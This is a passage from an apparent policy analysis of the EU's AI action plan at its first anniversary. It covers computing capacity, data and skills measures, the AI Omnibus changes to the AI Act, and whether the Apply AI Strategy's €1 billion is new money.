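A site equal to 1% of the world's quarterly chip sales in July 2026 would thus equal only about 0.15% of quarterly sales when it opened. Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* that the world's total capacity tripled in 2025, which means it grew by about 10 million H100-equivalents. At that pace, the world added as much capacity as the phase 1 minimum for all seven gigafactories combined in about eight days.

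The trend may not last. Growth has already slowed from about sixfold a year in 2023, and Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. If sales doubled only every 18 months from now on, they would grow by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.7 between the call and the first opening.

Waiting also benefits the buyer, because a consortium that orders its chips later can get newer ones. But the tender's minimums are fixed in H100-equivalents, so the operator could meet them with fewer of the newer chips.

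### What smaller machines are good for

These comparisons matter most for companies that want to train the most advanced models. Epoch AI projected from past trends that the largest training run could use around 2.5 million H100-equivalents within two years. Neither the AI factories nor all seven gigafactories at full capacity would come close to that.

But few European organisations need so much computing power. The think tank interface argues that Europe has too few leading AI developers to use the gigafactories' full capacity. Other uses could take up some of the rest. According to Epoch AI, much of the world's AI computing happens outside the leading AI companies, in fields such as biology, robotics, image generation and recommendation systems.

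The existing AI factories can already serve many of these users. Companies can fine-tune and test models, and train specialised ones for tasks such as spotting faults in a production line. Researchers can train small and medium-sized language models from scratch. One example is EuroLLM-9B, which covers all 24 official EU languages. Its developers trained it on 400 H100s of MareNostrum 5, the supercomputer that now serves the Barcelona AI factory. JUPITER has more than 50 times that many processors. EuroLLM-9B was trained before EuroHPC selected the Barcelona factory, so it shows what the hardware can do but is not a result of the AI factory scheme.

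There is also enough capacity to help a fair number of start-ups. The 57,428 processors would provide about 500 million processor-hours a year if they ran without a break. If EuroHPC controlled half of that time and gave companies the full 30% it allows them, companies would get about 75 million hours. This would cover around 1,500 of the largest Fast Lane allocations, or one for every four or five of the 6,800 AI start-ups the Commission counted in the EU. Many projects need much less than the maximum, so the machines could serve more companies.

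## Data, skills and simpler rules

A start-up with time on a supercomputer also needs suitable data, skilled staff and a clear idea of which rules apply to it. The Commission's main statement of April 2026 included no figures on any of these.

### The Data Union Strategy and the Data Labs

The Commission promised a data strategy by the end of September 2025 and adopted it on 19 November. According to the European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025), AI developers could use up publicly available training data between 2026 and 2032, while much other valuable data remains inaccessible outside the organisations that collected it. The Commission wants to give developers more access to such data, simplify the rules on sharing it, and remove unjustified barriers to moving data across the EU's borders.

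The strategy builds on "common European data spaces", in which organisations from one sector share data on agreed terms. The Commission invested €336 million in 14 of them between 2021 and 2024 and plans around €100 million more from 2026. One holds anonymised cancer scans and should have more than 60 million images by 2027.

The Data Labs planned for the AI factories would help companies find data in these spaces and elsewhere. Their staff would clean and label the data, remove or mask personal details, and advise on the law. They could also help create synthetic data, which is artificial but has the same statistical patterns as real data.

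The Commission gives the example of a company whose software predicts when electric vehicles will need maintenance. The company needs sensor readings from many different cars and charging stations, but manufacturers are reluctant to share them because of trade secrets, privacy and competition. Through a Data Lab it could obtain:

- anonymised, combined datasets from charging operators and participating carmakers
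- tools to convert the different sensor formats into a common one
- a way to learn from live readings without copying them, by training the model on each carmaker's own system (a method called federated learning)
- advice on its rights under the Data Act, the EU law on access to data from connected products.

The AI factory would supply the computing power. Taking part is voluntary, and data holders decide who can use their data and how. A lab can make sharing safer and cheaper, but a carmaker that sees no benefit in helping an outside software company can still refuse.

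The Commission planned to launch the first labs by the end of 2025. In late April 2026, just after the plan's first anniversary, EuroHPC JU (2026) invited proposals for a three-year project to connect the labs across Europe. The project will also coordinate the AI factories and antennas, and set up a European service that supplies data from the open web. Its indicative budget is €25 million, of which the EU will pay up to half. Applications closed on 23 June 2026, so the work will run until at least mid-2029.

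Some AI factories already offer help with data. LUMI, the one in Finland, provides a "dataset-as-a-service" free to start-ups, smaller companies and academic researchers. But when its staff presented the service at an industry forum, LUMI still described the Data Labs as "upcoming" and its own Research Data Lab as a plan. The Commission does not appear to have published how many labs have opened since or how many companies have used them.

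The Commission also promised in the strategy that, by the end of 2026, it would open up 30 million digitised cultural works for AI training and expand the list of public datasets that governments must provide free of charge.

It also proposed changing the data rules through the Digital Omnibus. (An omnibus is a single bill that amends several laws.) The bill would merge four data laws into one and clarify when companies may train AI on personal data. It is separate from the AI Omnibus, which amends the AI Act.

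### The AI Skills Academy

The Commission planned to launch the AI Skills Academy in the second quarter of 2025, but in that quarter it opened only the competition to run it. Applicants had until October. In April 2026 the Commission wrote that work on the Academy was progressing, but the winning project, AISHA, did not start until 1 May. The formal launch came on 30 June 2026, a year after the original target, according to the European Commission's *Three new academies launched at Digital Skills EU Days* (2026).

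AISHA runs until April 2030. It has 30 funded organisations and 12 associated partners in 17 countries, and a total budget of €6,996,258, according to VUB's *Artificial Intelligence Skills Hub Academy*. (VUB, a university in Brussels, is one of the partners.)

The call for proposals, described in the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *DIGITAL-2025-SKILLS-08-GENAI-ACADEMY-STEP*, offered €7 million of EU money to cover half of the costs, so a project that received all of it would cost about €14 million. The figure VUB gives is so close to €7 million that it may be the EU grant alone rather than the whole budget.

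Either way, the Academy is small. VUB's share is about €196,000, or €49,000 a year. By comparison, the Digital Europe Programme has invested more than €294 million in digital skills of all kinds. The Commission planned €7 million for a second project, on the skills needed to develop and run AI models at the AI factories.

The European Commission's *Advanced Digital Skills* (2025) requires the Academy to run at least one master's programme in generative AI, one vocational training scheme, and on-the-job training for each type of worker it covers. The apprenticeship programme will be full-time, and 15% of its places must go to unemployed people or young professionals returning from abroad.

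These requirements are based on the number of programmes, so a master's course with 20 students would meet them as well as one with 2,000. The Commission did say that bids aiming for high student numbers were likely to score better. AISHA plans a public-facing skills platform and a live dashboard to track its results, but neither the Commission nor VUB has said how many people have been trained so far. The partners first met only in late May, so few or none may have been trained by December.

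Another training scheme is further behind. The Commission wants to fund executive master's programmes called "AI for Business". In a January 2026 reply under its *Preparing Europe’s Workforce for the Age of AI*, an official said the first call would probably come in the last quarter of 2026 or early 2027.

### The gateway office in India

The EU also wants to recruit skilled workers from abroad. On 18 February 2026 it opened its first European Legal Gateway Office, in New Delhi, as a pilot for people in information and communications technology. The office tells Indian students, researchers and professionals how they can move to each of the 27 member states and which qualifications they need, according to *Launch of the European Legal Gateway Office pilot* (2026) by the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service.

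The International Centre for Migration Policy Development (ICMPD), an intergovernmental organisation, runs the project. A second office in Brussels works with employers, universities and national governments, and a website collects information on jobs and visas. Applicants still need a visa or residence permit from the country they want to move to, so the office can explain the rules but cannot speed up national procedures.

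The office had been open for seven weeks at the anniversary. Neither the EEAS nor ICMPD gave a budget in its launch announcement, and no count of the people the office has helped seems to be public. ICMPD's *EU and India launch online hub for ICT professionals* (2026) describes a one-stop shop for "up to 20 million ICT specialists by 2030". This is probably a garbled version of an existing EU target of 20 million ICT specialists working in the EU by that year.

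The office covers the whole ICT sector, so even a future count of its users would not show how many AI specialists had come to Europe. The action plan referred to opening the first "offices", but there is only one so far.

### How the AI Act sorts systems by risk

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring that leads to unfair treatment. Developers of high-risk systems must, among other things, manage risks, keep records and make human oversight possible. Some of these systems are stand-alone and used in sensitive areas such as employment, education, credit and law enforcement, while others are safety-related parts of products such as lifts and medical devices. A third group mainly has to be transparent. For example, a chatbot's users must know that they are talking to a machine. Most other systems, such as spam filters, have few or no specific obligations. General-purpose AI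 models, which can do many different tasks, have their own rules.

### What the AI Omnibus changed

The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. But the technical standards that would help companies show compliance were late, which created "genuine legal uncertainty", according to the law firm Cooley. Many countries were also slow to set up the authorities and testing arrangements they needed.

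On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the AI Omnibus, which would have started the high-risk rules once standards or other support were ready, with December 2027 and August 2028 as the latest dates. The Parliament and the Council turned those two dates into fixed start dates, so companies know when the rules begin even if the standards are late again.

The Omnibus was still a proposal when the Commission listed it among its achievements in April 2026. The Parliament had adopted its amendments two weeks earlier, on 26 March. Negotiators reached a deal on 7 May, and the Parliament approved it on 16 June (European Parliament, 2026), followed by the Council on 29 June. The law entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*.

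The table shows the main changes. The source for the new dates is Leaseurope, a trade association, and the source for most of the other changes is the law itself, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

| Subject | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | Rules apply from 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems in products | Rules apply from 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
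| Staff knowledge of AI | Companies must ensure a sufficient level | Companies must take measures to support it |
| AI in machinery | Full high-risk rules of the AI Act | Similar requirements under machinery law, due by 2 August 2028 |
| Sensitive personal data | Developers of high-risk systems may use it to detect bias, in exceptional cases | Organisations using those systems, and developers and users of other AI, may do so too |
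| Small mid-caps (companies slightly too big to count as small or medium-sized) | No special treatment | Some of the relief that smaller companies get |
| Sexual images of people without their consent, and child sexual abuse material | No specific ban in the AI Act | Ban on AI systems for making them |

The Omnibus also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. The new definition covers an AI system meant to stop lift doors from closing on someone, but not one that only makes the lift more efficient.

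Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, the requirements for machinery will move to another law. For this to work, the Commission has to write them into the machinery rules in time.

The ban on sexual images, which was not in the Commission's proposal, makes the law stricter. Developers may not sell a system intended to make such images, or one that can foreseeably and repeatedly produce them and lacks reasonable safeguards. A person or company using an AI system breaks the ban only by using it to make such images.

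The Commission's AI Office gets a larger role in enforcing the AI Act, including for certain systems built on general-purpose models, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*.

### Certainty for companies or weaker protection?

The European Commission argued that 2025 consultations had revealed practical problems it needed to solve before the rest of the Act could work. Investors had also pressed for simpler rules. GÉANT's *The EU Digital Package and what it could mean* (2025) reports that some people thought the wider package of November 2025 did not go far enough, while Politico saw it as the end of Brussels's ambition to be the world's leading technology regulator.

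European Digital Rights, a network of campaign groups, called the same package a major rollback of digital protections. In a joint opinion in January 2026, the EU's data protection authorities, the European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, supported simplification but were concerned about delaying the high-risk rules. They also wanted to keep companies' duty to make sure staff understand AI. The Commission had proposed replacing that duty with encouragement from governments, but the final law keeps a weaker version of the duty.

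The delay matters most to the people these systems assess. For example, the high-risk rules for AI that employers use to rank job applications were due to apply from August 2026, but now start 16 months later. Applicants still have rights under data protection and anti-discrimination law, but discrimination can be hard to prove without the records and checks that the AI Act requires.

The missing standards are a good reason for some delay, especially for small companies. A developer can comply without them, but it has to decide for itself what a requirement such as "appropriate" accuracy means and hope that the authorities agree. This argument does not apply to the duty on staff knowledge, since the Commission and lawmakers justified weakening it mainly by its cost to smaller companies.

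The changes on bias could help or harm the people the Act is meant to protect. A company often cannot tell whether its software treats ethnic groups differently without data on ethnicity, but collecting this data creates a new privacy risk. The law allows this only where strictly necessary and with safeguards.

The Omnibus also created some uncertainty. For eight months, companies had to prepare for an August 2026 deadline that the Commission was trying to postpone. Companies that prepared on time may have spent money earlier than they needed to, and those that waited risked being unprepared if no deal was reached.

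### The AI Act Service Desk

The Commission promised a help desk for the AI Act by July 2025 and launched it on 8 October. The help desk is part of a website that also has a searchable version of the Act and a "Compliance Checker", which helps companies find out whether they have obligations under the Act and how to meet them.

A company that still has questions, such as whether its system is high-risk or when a rule starts to apply, can send them to the desk. According to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, companies can use an online form to write in any official EU language and get the answer by email. The desk's experts work closely with the AI Office.

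The law firm RPC notes in *EU Commission advances AI Act rollout with new Service Desk* (2026) that the website's tools do not replace legal advice. A developer that relies on the checker but gets its system's purpose wrong could still break the law.

The Commission does not seem to have published how many questions the desk has received, how many come from small companies or how long the desk takes to answer, so there is no public evidence of how much the desk has helped.

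## What the €1 billion for AI adoption pays for

Unclear rules are one reason European companies hold back from using AI. Many smaller firms also fear that it is too complicated or expensive, according to the European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy* (2025). The Commission adopted the strategy on 8 October 2025 to get industry and public bodies to use more AI, and announced around €1 billion to fund the strategy.

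### The strategy and its "AI first" policy

The Commission wanted more EU businesses to use AI. Only 13.5% did in 2024, and among small and medium-sized companies the share was 12.6%. Eurostat, the EU's statistics office, put the overall share at 20% for 2025, but the strategy came out too late that year to explain the rise. These figures cover companies with at least ten employees and count any use of AI, so a company that drafts its newsletter with a chatbot counts the same as one that has automated a production line.

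As in the action plan, the Commission set no target for raising the share. It planned to set up an AI Observatory by mid-2026 to measure AI's effect on each sector, and to use the results to propose a target for AI investment.

The strategy covers the public sector and ten groups of industries: healthcare, robotics, manufacturing and construction, defence and space, transport, telecoms, energy, climate and environment, farming and food, and culture and media. The German Marshall Fund's *The EU's Adoption Bet* counts more than 50 planned actions for them, including a competition to discover new drugs with AI, self-driving vehicles in selected cities, and small film studios that specialise in AI-enhanced production.

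Under the "AI first" policy, the Commission encourages organisations to consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic or policy decisions, to weigh the benefits against the risks, and to build on European products. The AI ethics researcher Dignum (2026) objects in *Apply AI* that an organisation should first ask what it wants to achieve, for whom, and whether AI is the right means. She thinks a default in favour of AI puts the burden of proof on those who have doubts.

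For smaller companies, the more practical part of the strategy is advice. The Commission has turned more than 250 European Digital Innovation Hubs into "Experience Centres for AI" that help local firms choose, test and run AI tools.

The €1 billion funds a limited number of projects, in the hope that other organisations will copy or use the results. It is too little to buy AI for companies directly. Divided among the EU's 2.2 million manufacturing companies alone, it would come to about €450 each.

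### From work programme to payment

A €9 million call for pilot projects in medical imaging illustrates how the Commission spends this money. The topic comes from the Digital Europe Programme's 2025–2027 work programme. Money at this stage is "earmarked", meaning the Commission has given it a purpose but no organisation has a right to it yet.

The Commission opened the call on 21 April 2026 and took bids until 1 October, according to the European Commission's *Info Day on digital health topics under the DIGITAL Europe Programme* (2026). It plans to fund two projects with €4.5 million each. The EU pays 50% of the costs, so the winners must cover the other €4.5 million per project themselves or get it from other funders.

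Experts then score the bids. EU financial rules normally give the Commission six months after the deadline to inform applicants and another three to sign the grants, so these grants should be signed by July 2027. The Commission owes an organisation money only once its grant is signed. It usually pays an advance at the start and the rest as the project reports its costs. The pilots should last about 36 months, so the final payment may not arrive until the second half of 2030.

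The Commission can also award less than it set aside if a call attracts too few good bids, so the €1 billion is best read as an upper limit.

When the Commission cited the €1 billion on 9 April 2026, it had not yet opened the imaging call. Three other parts of the strategy were still open for applications.

| Part of the strategy | On 9 April 2026 | By early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two Horizon Europe calls, €307.3 million | Open for bids until 15 April | Bids closed; grants normally due by mid-December |
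| Medical imaging pilots, €9 million | Not yet open | Bids closed; grants normally due by July 2027 |
| Network of AI-powered screening centres | Open to new members until 10 April | Almost 350 members |
| Frontier AI grand challenge | Open for bids until 13 April | Winner chosen; model expected in 2027 |

### What is in the €1 billion

The Commission names four programmes as the main sources of the €1 billion: Horizon Europe, the Digital Europe Programme, EU4Health (the EU's health programme) and Creative Europe (its culture programme). It does not appear to have published a list of the funding calls that make up the total, or a breakdown by sector. The sum seems to be EU money only, unlike the €200 billion of InvestAI. *European Commission unveils 'Apply AI' strategy and 'AI in Science' strategy* (2025), from the British trade association techUK, describes contributions from member states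 and companies as additional to the €1 billion.

The largest identifiable parts of the €1 billion are the two Horizon Europe calls that the Commission opened in January 2026, worth €221.8 million and €85.5 million. Together they equal almost a third of the total, but they also fund much besides AI. The table sorts the themes listed in ERA Portal Austria's *EU invests over €307 million in artificial intelligence and related technologies* (2026) by how closely they relate to AI adoption.

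| Theme | Call | Relation to AI adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy AI services and data solutions | €221.8 million | Direct |
| Next-generation AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) | €85.5 million | Research that could lead to products |
| Robotics | Both | Partial; robotics is one of the strategy's sectors, but not all of the work is on AI |
| Quantum technologies, photonics (technology based on light) and virtual worlds | €221.8 million | Little or none |
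| Open Internet Stack, a set of open internet software | €221.8 million, of which over €40 million for this | Little or none |
| Advanced materials with better sensing | €85.5 million | Little or none |

Not all of the €307.3 million is for AI adoption. The Open Internet Stack is the only item in this breakdown with a published amount. Subtracting it leaves about €267 million, which AI and robotics share with quantum technologies, photonics, virtual worlds and materials.

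Horizon Europe is also a research programme. A project on AI agents that starts in early 2027 may need several years to produce something a company can use, and someone then has to turn it into a product. These grants may help adoption in the 2030s, but they will do little to raise the adoption rates in the next few Eurostat surveys.

The Digital Europe Programme funds work closer to everyday use, but its calls are smaller. Besides the €9 million for medical imaging, its April 2026 calls included €24 million for digital health services and €12.5 million for training in advanced digital skills, according to ERA Portal Austria (2026). The health services are part of the European Health Data Space, a system for sharing medical data, and the training is not limited to AI.

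Some of the €1 billion also overlaps with the nearly €700 million that the Commission had already promised for the GenAI4EU initiative in the action plan, so adding the two sums would count some money twice. The Commission plans to fund up to four pilots of generative AI in public administrations through a GenAI4EU call.

### The AI-powered screening centres

In Turin on 3 October 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced the network of screening centres, whose funding was still unclear at the time, according to Agence Europe's *Ursula von der Leyen announces creation of future European medical network* (2025). The network aims to detect cancer and cardiovascular disease earlier, including in areas with few doctors. AI can, for example, mark suspicious spots on a scan or put the most urgent cases at the top of a radiologist's list.

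The European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres is made up of existing hospitals and other healthcare organisations. In February 2026 the Commission invited those that already used AI or were preparing to introduce it to sign up (European Commission, *Join the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres*, 2026). Members compare how AI tools perform in their clinics and exchange experience with researchers and companies.

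Almost 270 organisations, including some from neighbouring countries, joined the network in the first round, according to the European Commission's *First meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres* (2026). They met online on 11 May and discussed examples from stroke, melanoma, lung cancer and heart imaging. They also discussed whether a hospital should develop its own AI or buy it.

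A second round ran until 10 September. By November the network had almost 350 members from all 27 member states, according to the European Commission's *Second meeting of the European Network of AI-Powered Advanced Screening Centres*. EIBIR, a European institute for medical imaging research, had reported that the network was expected to cover every member state by the end of 2029. It met that target three years early, which was possible because a country counts as covered once it has one registered hospital.

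The second meeting, on 28 October, was about organising the work. The network plans three groups: one on cancer, one on cardiovascular disease, and one on regulation, ethics and trust. The groups are meant to produce case studies, checklists and recommendations for hospitals that want to introduce AI. The next meeting is due in late January 2027.

The Commission had planned to establish the network by the second quarter of 2027, so it is ahead of schedule. But so far it is a forum for exchanging advice. The Commission's reports on the two meetings include no figures on how many patients the members have screened with AI or how many diseases they have caught earlier as a result.

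Joining the initiative does not appear to come with a grant. The clearest source of money is the €9 million imaging call, which will fund only two projects. They will test cloud-based AI systems that help detect disease and prioritise critical cases. Split among all the members, the money would come to about €26,000 each, a small sum for a hospital.

A larger health project, the Cardiovascular Health Data and AI Network (CHAIN), started in October 2026. The European Society of Cardiology leads the project, which has 53 partners in 20 countries and €20 million in funding, according to CHAIN's *United for Healthier Hearts*. It aims to move heart-related AI from testing into regular use. *European initiative to accelerate AI uptake in cardiovascular care* (2026) reports that the money comes from EU4Health. It is unclear whether the Commission counts it towards the €1 billion.

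### The frontier AI grand challenge

The frontier AI grand challenge, which the Commission launched with EuroHPC on 13 February 2026, is a competition to build a large European AI model. Applicants had to propose a general-purpose model equivalent to at least 400 billion parameters and design it to outperform the best existing systems on a range of tasks (EuroHPC JU, 2026). They also needed experience with large models and had to commit to open science and the AI Act (European DIGITAL SME Alliance, *Call for SMEs to Join the Frontier AI Grand Challenge*).

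The prize is up to 2.5% of EuroHPC's total computing capacity for one year. On 19 June the Commission chose the EUROPA consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, according to the European Commission's *Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner* (2026). Its partners include two institutes of Germany's Fraunhofer research organisation. The consortium plans to build an open-source model with about 500 billion parameters that works in all 24 official EU languages, and expects to release it in 2027, as 葉 (2026) reports in *歐洲 AI 自主計畫 EUROPA 挑戰美中科技巨擘*.

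Domyn (2026) calls the prize one of the largest allocations of AI computing the EU has ever granted. A 2.5% share of the 57,428 processors in EuroHPC's machines would put the prize at about 1,400 processors, or between 900 and 1,400 H100-equivalents. Over a year, these would provide roughly 8–12 million H100-hours, worth €20–31 million at the €2.50 an hour in EuroHPC's gigafactory example.

Whether this is enough depends on the model's design. Meta needed about 31 million H100-hours to train Llama 3.1, a model with 405 billion parameters released in 2024. Llama uses all of its parameters for every word it processes. EuroHPC suggests a design called mixture of experts, which needs less computing because only some parts of the model are active at a time. The Chinese company DeepSeek used this design for its V3 model, which has 671 billion parameters, and reported needing about 2.8 million hours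 on a variant of the H100.

The prize should therefore be enough to train a model of the planned size. Outperforming the best systems is much harder. The largest training run that Epoch AI projects within two years would use well over a thousand times as much computing power as EUROPA gets from EuroHPC. Parameter count is also a poor measure of quality, because a model's abilities depend just as much on its data and training. The most useful result may be an open model that works well in smaller languages such as Maltese or Estonian, which large American and Chinese developers have less reason to prioritise.

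Domyn has already built models with 263 billion and 355 billion parameters, according to heise online's *400 Billion Parameter Model*. It may also be able to add its own computing power, because in August 2026 it raised about $1.1 billion, roughly 90% of it debt, to expand a supercomputer it built with Nvidia in southern Italy (Stanciuc, 2026, *Milan’s Domyn raises over $1bn Europe’s largest AI round, mostly in debt*).

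The EUROPA model does not exist yet. In October Domyn released a much smaller model of its own, Domyn Edge, which has 4 billion parameters and was trained on the EuroHPC supercomputer Leonardo. Domyn's chief executive, Uljan Sharka, sees two obstacles to advanced AI in Europe, according to 葉. They are a lack of investment and the difficulty of persuading European companies to use systems developed in Europe. The prize helps with investment but not with persuading companies, which matters more for a strategy meant to increase the use of AI.

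### AI in public administrations

Public bodies may be further along in adopting AI than businesses. In a survey cited in the strategy, 52% of public managers said their administration had introduced at least one AI system, and 63% were planning new projects. These figures are not comparable with Eurostat's figures for businesses, because a ministry with thousands of staff is more likely to have at least one AI system than a company with 15 employees. In 2024 the Commission's monitoring service recorded more than 1,200 uses of AI in public administrations across the EU.

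The European Commission's anniversary report on public administrations found practical opportunities for using AI but also common problems. It concluded that countries need to coordinate to use successful systems more widely.

Officials from 16 member states had described some of those problems at a workshop in March 2026. They wanted to turn strategies into working services faster, but old computer systems and limited capacity held them back. They asked for practical guidance, better skills, and clear arrangements for data protection and transparency from the start of a project. They also wanted more European tools that administrations could reuse instead of each developing their own.

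The Commission's response is a toolbox of open-source AI tools that administrations can share and a step-by-step guide called the PAIR Pathway. The guide starts with checking whether an administration is ready for AI and ends with expanding a system that works. The Commission had planned the toolbox for the second quarter of 2026. In April 2026, it still described the toolbox as "upcoming", and work on the guide was continuing.

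### Does the money have to go to European technology?

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology companies, welcomed the strategy's emphasis on European products but objected that nothing makes them compulsory. Its paper *The Apply AI Strategy* warned that Europe could end up using taxpayers' money "to subsidize deployments of foreign AI systems". The Alliance wants the Commission to fund only European-owned and European-governed AI that runs on European infrastructure.

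The text of the strategy supports the objection. The Commission encourages organisations to build on "European solutions", and the innovation hubs are to promote them. It goes furthest on public administrations, where it plans to use "primarily" European-made and open-source AI for some tools. But it does not make the use of European technology a general condition of funding, and the German Marshall Fund also found no specific requirements to use it.

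However, individual calls can be stricter. The medical imaging pilots have to use European AI algorithms, and the Commission's information session for bidders included guidance on "restricted calls", which limit who can take part. Companies and public bodies therefore have to read each call to find out whether the Commission has set such conditions.

A general condition could slow the adoption that the strategy is meant to speed up, because a manufacturer that could get a grant only for a European product might have to accept a weaker one, or might not apply at all. The alliance's members would also benefit from the rule, since they sell European products. And "European" is hard to define strictly in AI. The Commission chose Domyn's model to strengthen Europe's technological independence, for example, but Domyn relies on Nvidia's chips.

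## Whether the money is new

The Commission counts the €1 billion for AI adoption among the achievements of the action plan's first year. As critics point out, the money comes from programmes the EU had approved years earlier, but the Commission may still have changed how it uses the money.

### The charge of repackaging

Zuzanna Warso, director of research at Open Future, makes the most detailed version of the charge in *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026). The article appeared less than three weeks after the anniversary statement, and Open Future republished it in May. Warso argues that the Commission tends to announce a large figure and then assemble it from funds it has already committed. In this case, most of the money comes from Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme.

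Warso also points to the Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence of December 2018, in which the Commission aimed to invest at least €1 billion a year in AI from 2021 to 2027, mainly through the same two programmes. In 2026, she writes, "the same amount was announced as a fresh milestone".

The 2018 figure was annual and covered all kinds of AI, for a total of at least €7 billion over the whole period, while the €1 billion of 2025 is a single sum for adoption. The Commission also seems to have passed its 2018 goal. It now wants to double Horizon Europe's AI funding to over €3 billion a year, which implies that Horizon Europe alone was already spending about €1.5 billion a year. The €1 billion is therefore probably part of a larger flow of existing AI funding.

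Critics raised the issue as soon as the Commission announced the money. *EU launches strategy to foster ‘sovereign’ AI ecosystem*, an October 2025 article in the EU AI Industrial Policy Monitor newsletter, asked whether it was worth redirecting €1 billion of existing funds towards AI adoption and argued that the Commission should explain what it was giving up. The article counted at least 32 initiatives in the strategy but found that none of the bodies overseeing them was responsible for measuring whether the €1 billion worked.

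### Four meanings of "new"

Warso and the newsletter are making different complaints. If the Commission redirected the money, AI received funding that would have gone to something else, whereas if it only repackaged the money, only the name changed. The table separates these possibilities from two others, a larger EU budget and private investment.

| What may have happened | Evidence that would show it | Result for the €1 billion |
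|---|---|---|
| The EU budget grew | A higher total for a programme or for the seven-year budget | No sign of this |
| Money moved to AI from other uses | AI budget lines rise while others fall | Not for adoption in the Digital Europe Programme; possible in Horizon Europe |
| Existing AI money got a new label | The same call or budget line appears in an earlier document | True of at least some of the planned actions |
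| Private investors counted money they would have spent anyway | Investment follows earlier plans and trends | Relevant only to money that companies add to the grants |

This evidence is hard to collect because the EU has no common way of labelling AI spending. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors recommended one for all EU programmes. According to *From Frameworks to Factories* (Warso and Keseru, 2026), the Commission refused because of the cost and extra work, and the Council supported the refusal. Researchers therefore have to check each programme separately.

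### The Digital Europe Programme before and after

The Digital Europe Programme is the easiest to check. The Commission adopted its 2025–2027 work programme in March 2025 and amended it twice, first on 6 October 2025, two days before publishing the Apply AI Strategy, and again in March 2026. The table compares the original figures, from the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2025), with those after both amendments, from the European Commission's *Digital Europe Work Programme 2025* (2026).

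| Budget line | March 2025 | After both amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Apply AI Strategy implementation | €104 million | €87.3 million |
| European Digital Innovation Hubs | €273 million | €272.2 million |
| Data for the AI factories | €200.6 million | €192.3 million |
| Digital skills | €125 million | €109.5 million |
| Digital identity wallets and other public services | €147 million | €129.6 million |
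| Total, including lines not shown here | €1,305.9 million | €1,305.9 million |

The total did not grow. The Commission had also set aside money to carry out the Apply AI Strategy six months before the strategy existed, and that budget line has since shrunk by 16%. Including the innovation hubs, the money labelled "Apply AI" fell from €377 million to about €360 million.

The Commission says that in the October amendment it cut several actions and cancelled two others to pay for "emerging digital priorities". These included the AI gigafactories, according to *EU Updates Digital Europe Programme to Boost AI, Digital Identity* by CEPIS, a European association of IT professional bodies. The Commission also lists priorities with little connection to AI, such as an investment platform for affordable housing.

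The programme's 12 main budget lines now add up to about €65 million less than before, although the stated total is the same. Part of the difference has probably gone to the gigafactories. If so, the Commission has moved money towards computing and away from adoption, which is what it announced the €1 billion for.

Some of the strategy's actions are also older than the strategy. The March 2025 work programme already included pilots for AI in medical imaging and in screening. In April 2025 the Commission opened Digital Europe calls worth €140 million, of which, according to EUbusiness, €55 million was for generative AI in public administrations and several other purposes. In October the Commission listed generative AI for public administrations as an action under the new strategy, to be funded through a 2025 Digital Europe call.

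If the European Commission counts this call towards the €1 billion, it has presented the same money at least four times: first as part of the €1.3 billion in *Commission to invest €1.3 billion in artificial intelligence, cybersecurity and digital skills* (2025), then as part of the €140 million in calls, then as part of the €1 billion in October 2025, and then as part of the first-year results in April 2026.

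"Repackaging" is still a slightly unfair word for this, because the Commission had planned this money for the strategy from the start rather than renaming an unrelated project. Its March work programme had already referred to the "forthcoming Apply AI Strategy". But the October announcement did not increase this part of the funding.

### The Commission's reply

The Commission can argue that it was open about where the money came from. It listed the main programmes in the strategy and gave Horizon Europe and the Digital Europe Programme as examples when it announced the plan, according to the Cyprus Mail. The trade association techUK also understood that the strategy would draw on existing programmes.

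The Commission also had little choice, because it cannot enlarge the seven-year budget on its own. An AI strategy published in 2025 therefore had to rely mainly on programmes that would end in 2027. Warso accepts this, and grants that reallocating money has an effect because it shows that the Commission now sees AI as something to sell and use widely, and no longer mainly as a subject for research.

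A grant that helps a hospital test an AI tool does something different from a grant for basic research, even if both come from the same programme. This difference is a good defence of shifting priorities, but only where the Commission can show that they shifted. In the Digital Europe Programme, the adoption figures suggest the opposite.

### The promise to double AI funding

Horizon Europe could shift more money to AI. In October 2025 the European Commission (2025) announced plans to double the programme's annual investment in AI to over €3 billion. The increase would be at least €1.5 billion a year, more than the total for the Apply AI Strategy. Because Horizon Europe's total budget is fixed, the money would have to come from other research. The Commission has proposed €12.8 billion for the programme in 2027, so €3 billion would be almost a quarter of it.

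Progress is hard to measure. The Commission adopted the main Horizon Europe work programme for 2026–2027, worth €14 billion, two months after the promise. But it does not appear to have published how much of that money is for AI, or a yearly figure to compare with the €3 billion.

Some signs point to a shift. Ideal-ist, a network that advises applicants, reports that the Commission prepared the digital and industry calls in close cooperation with the Apply AI initiative, so these calls could reflect the new priorities, which the older Digital Europe calls could not. EURAXESS, the EU's information service for researchers, describes about €100 million for pilot projects on AI in science. Some of these projects will help laboratories use AI to plan and run experiments on their own.

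The two calls that opened in January 2026 add €307.3 million, bringing the total to about €407 million, though those calls also cover other technologies. That is much less than an extra €1.5 billion a year. But Horizon Europe also funds AI in areas such as health and climate research, so the real total is probably higher.

Some of the money in the doubling may also be counted twice. The Commission announced €600 million from Horizon Europe to give researchers and start-ups access to computing power, including at the gigafactories. This may overlap with the €1 billion the EU has set aside for gigafactory compute time.

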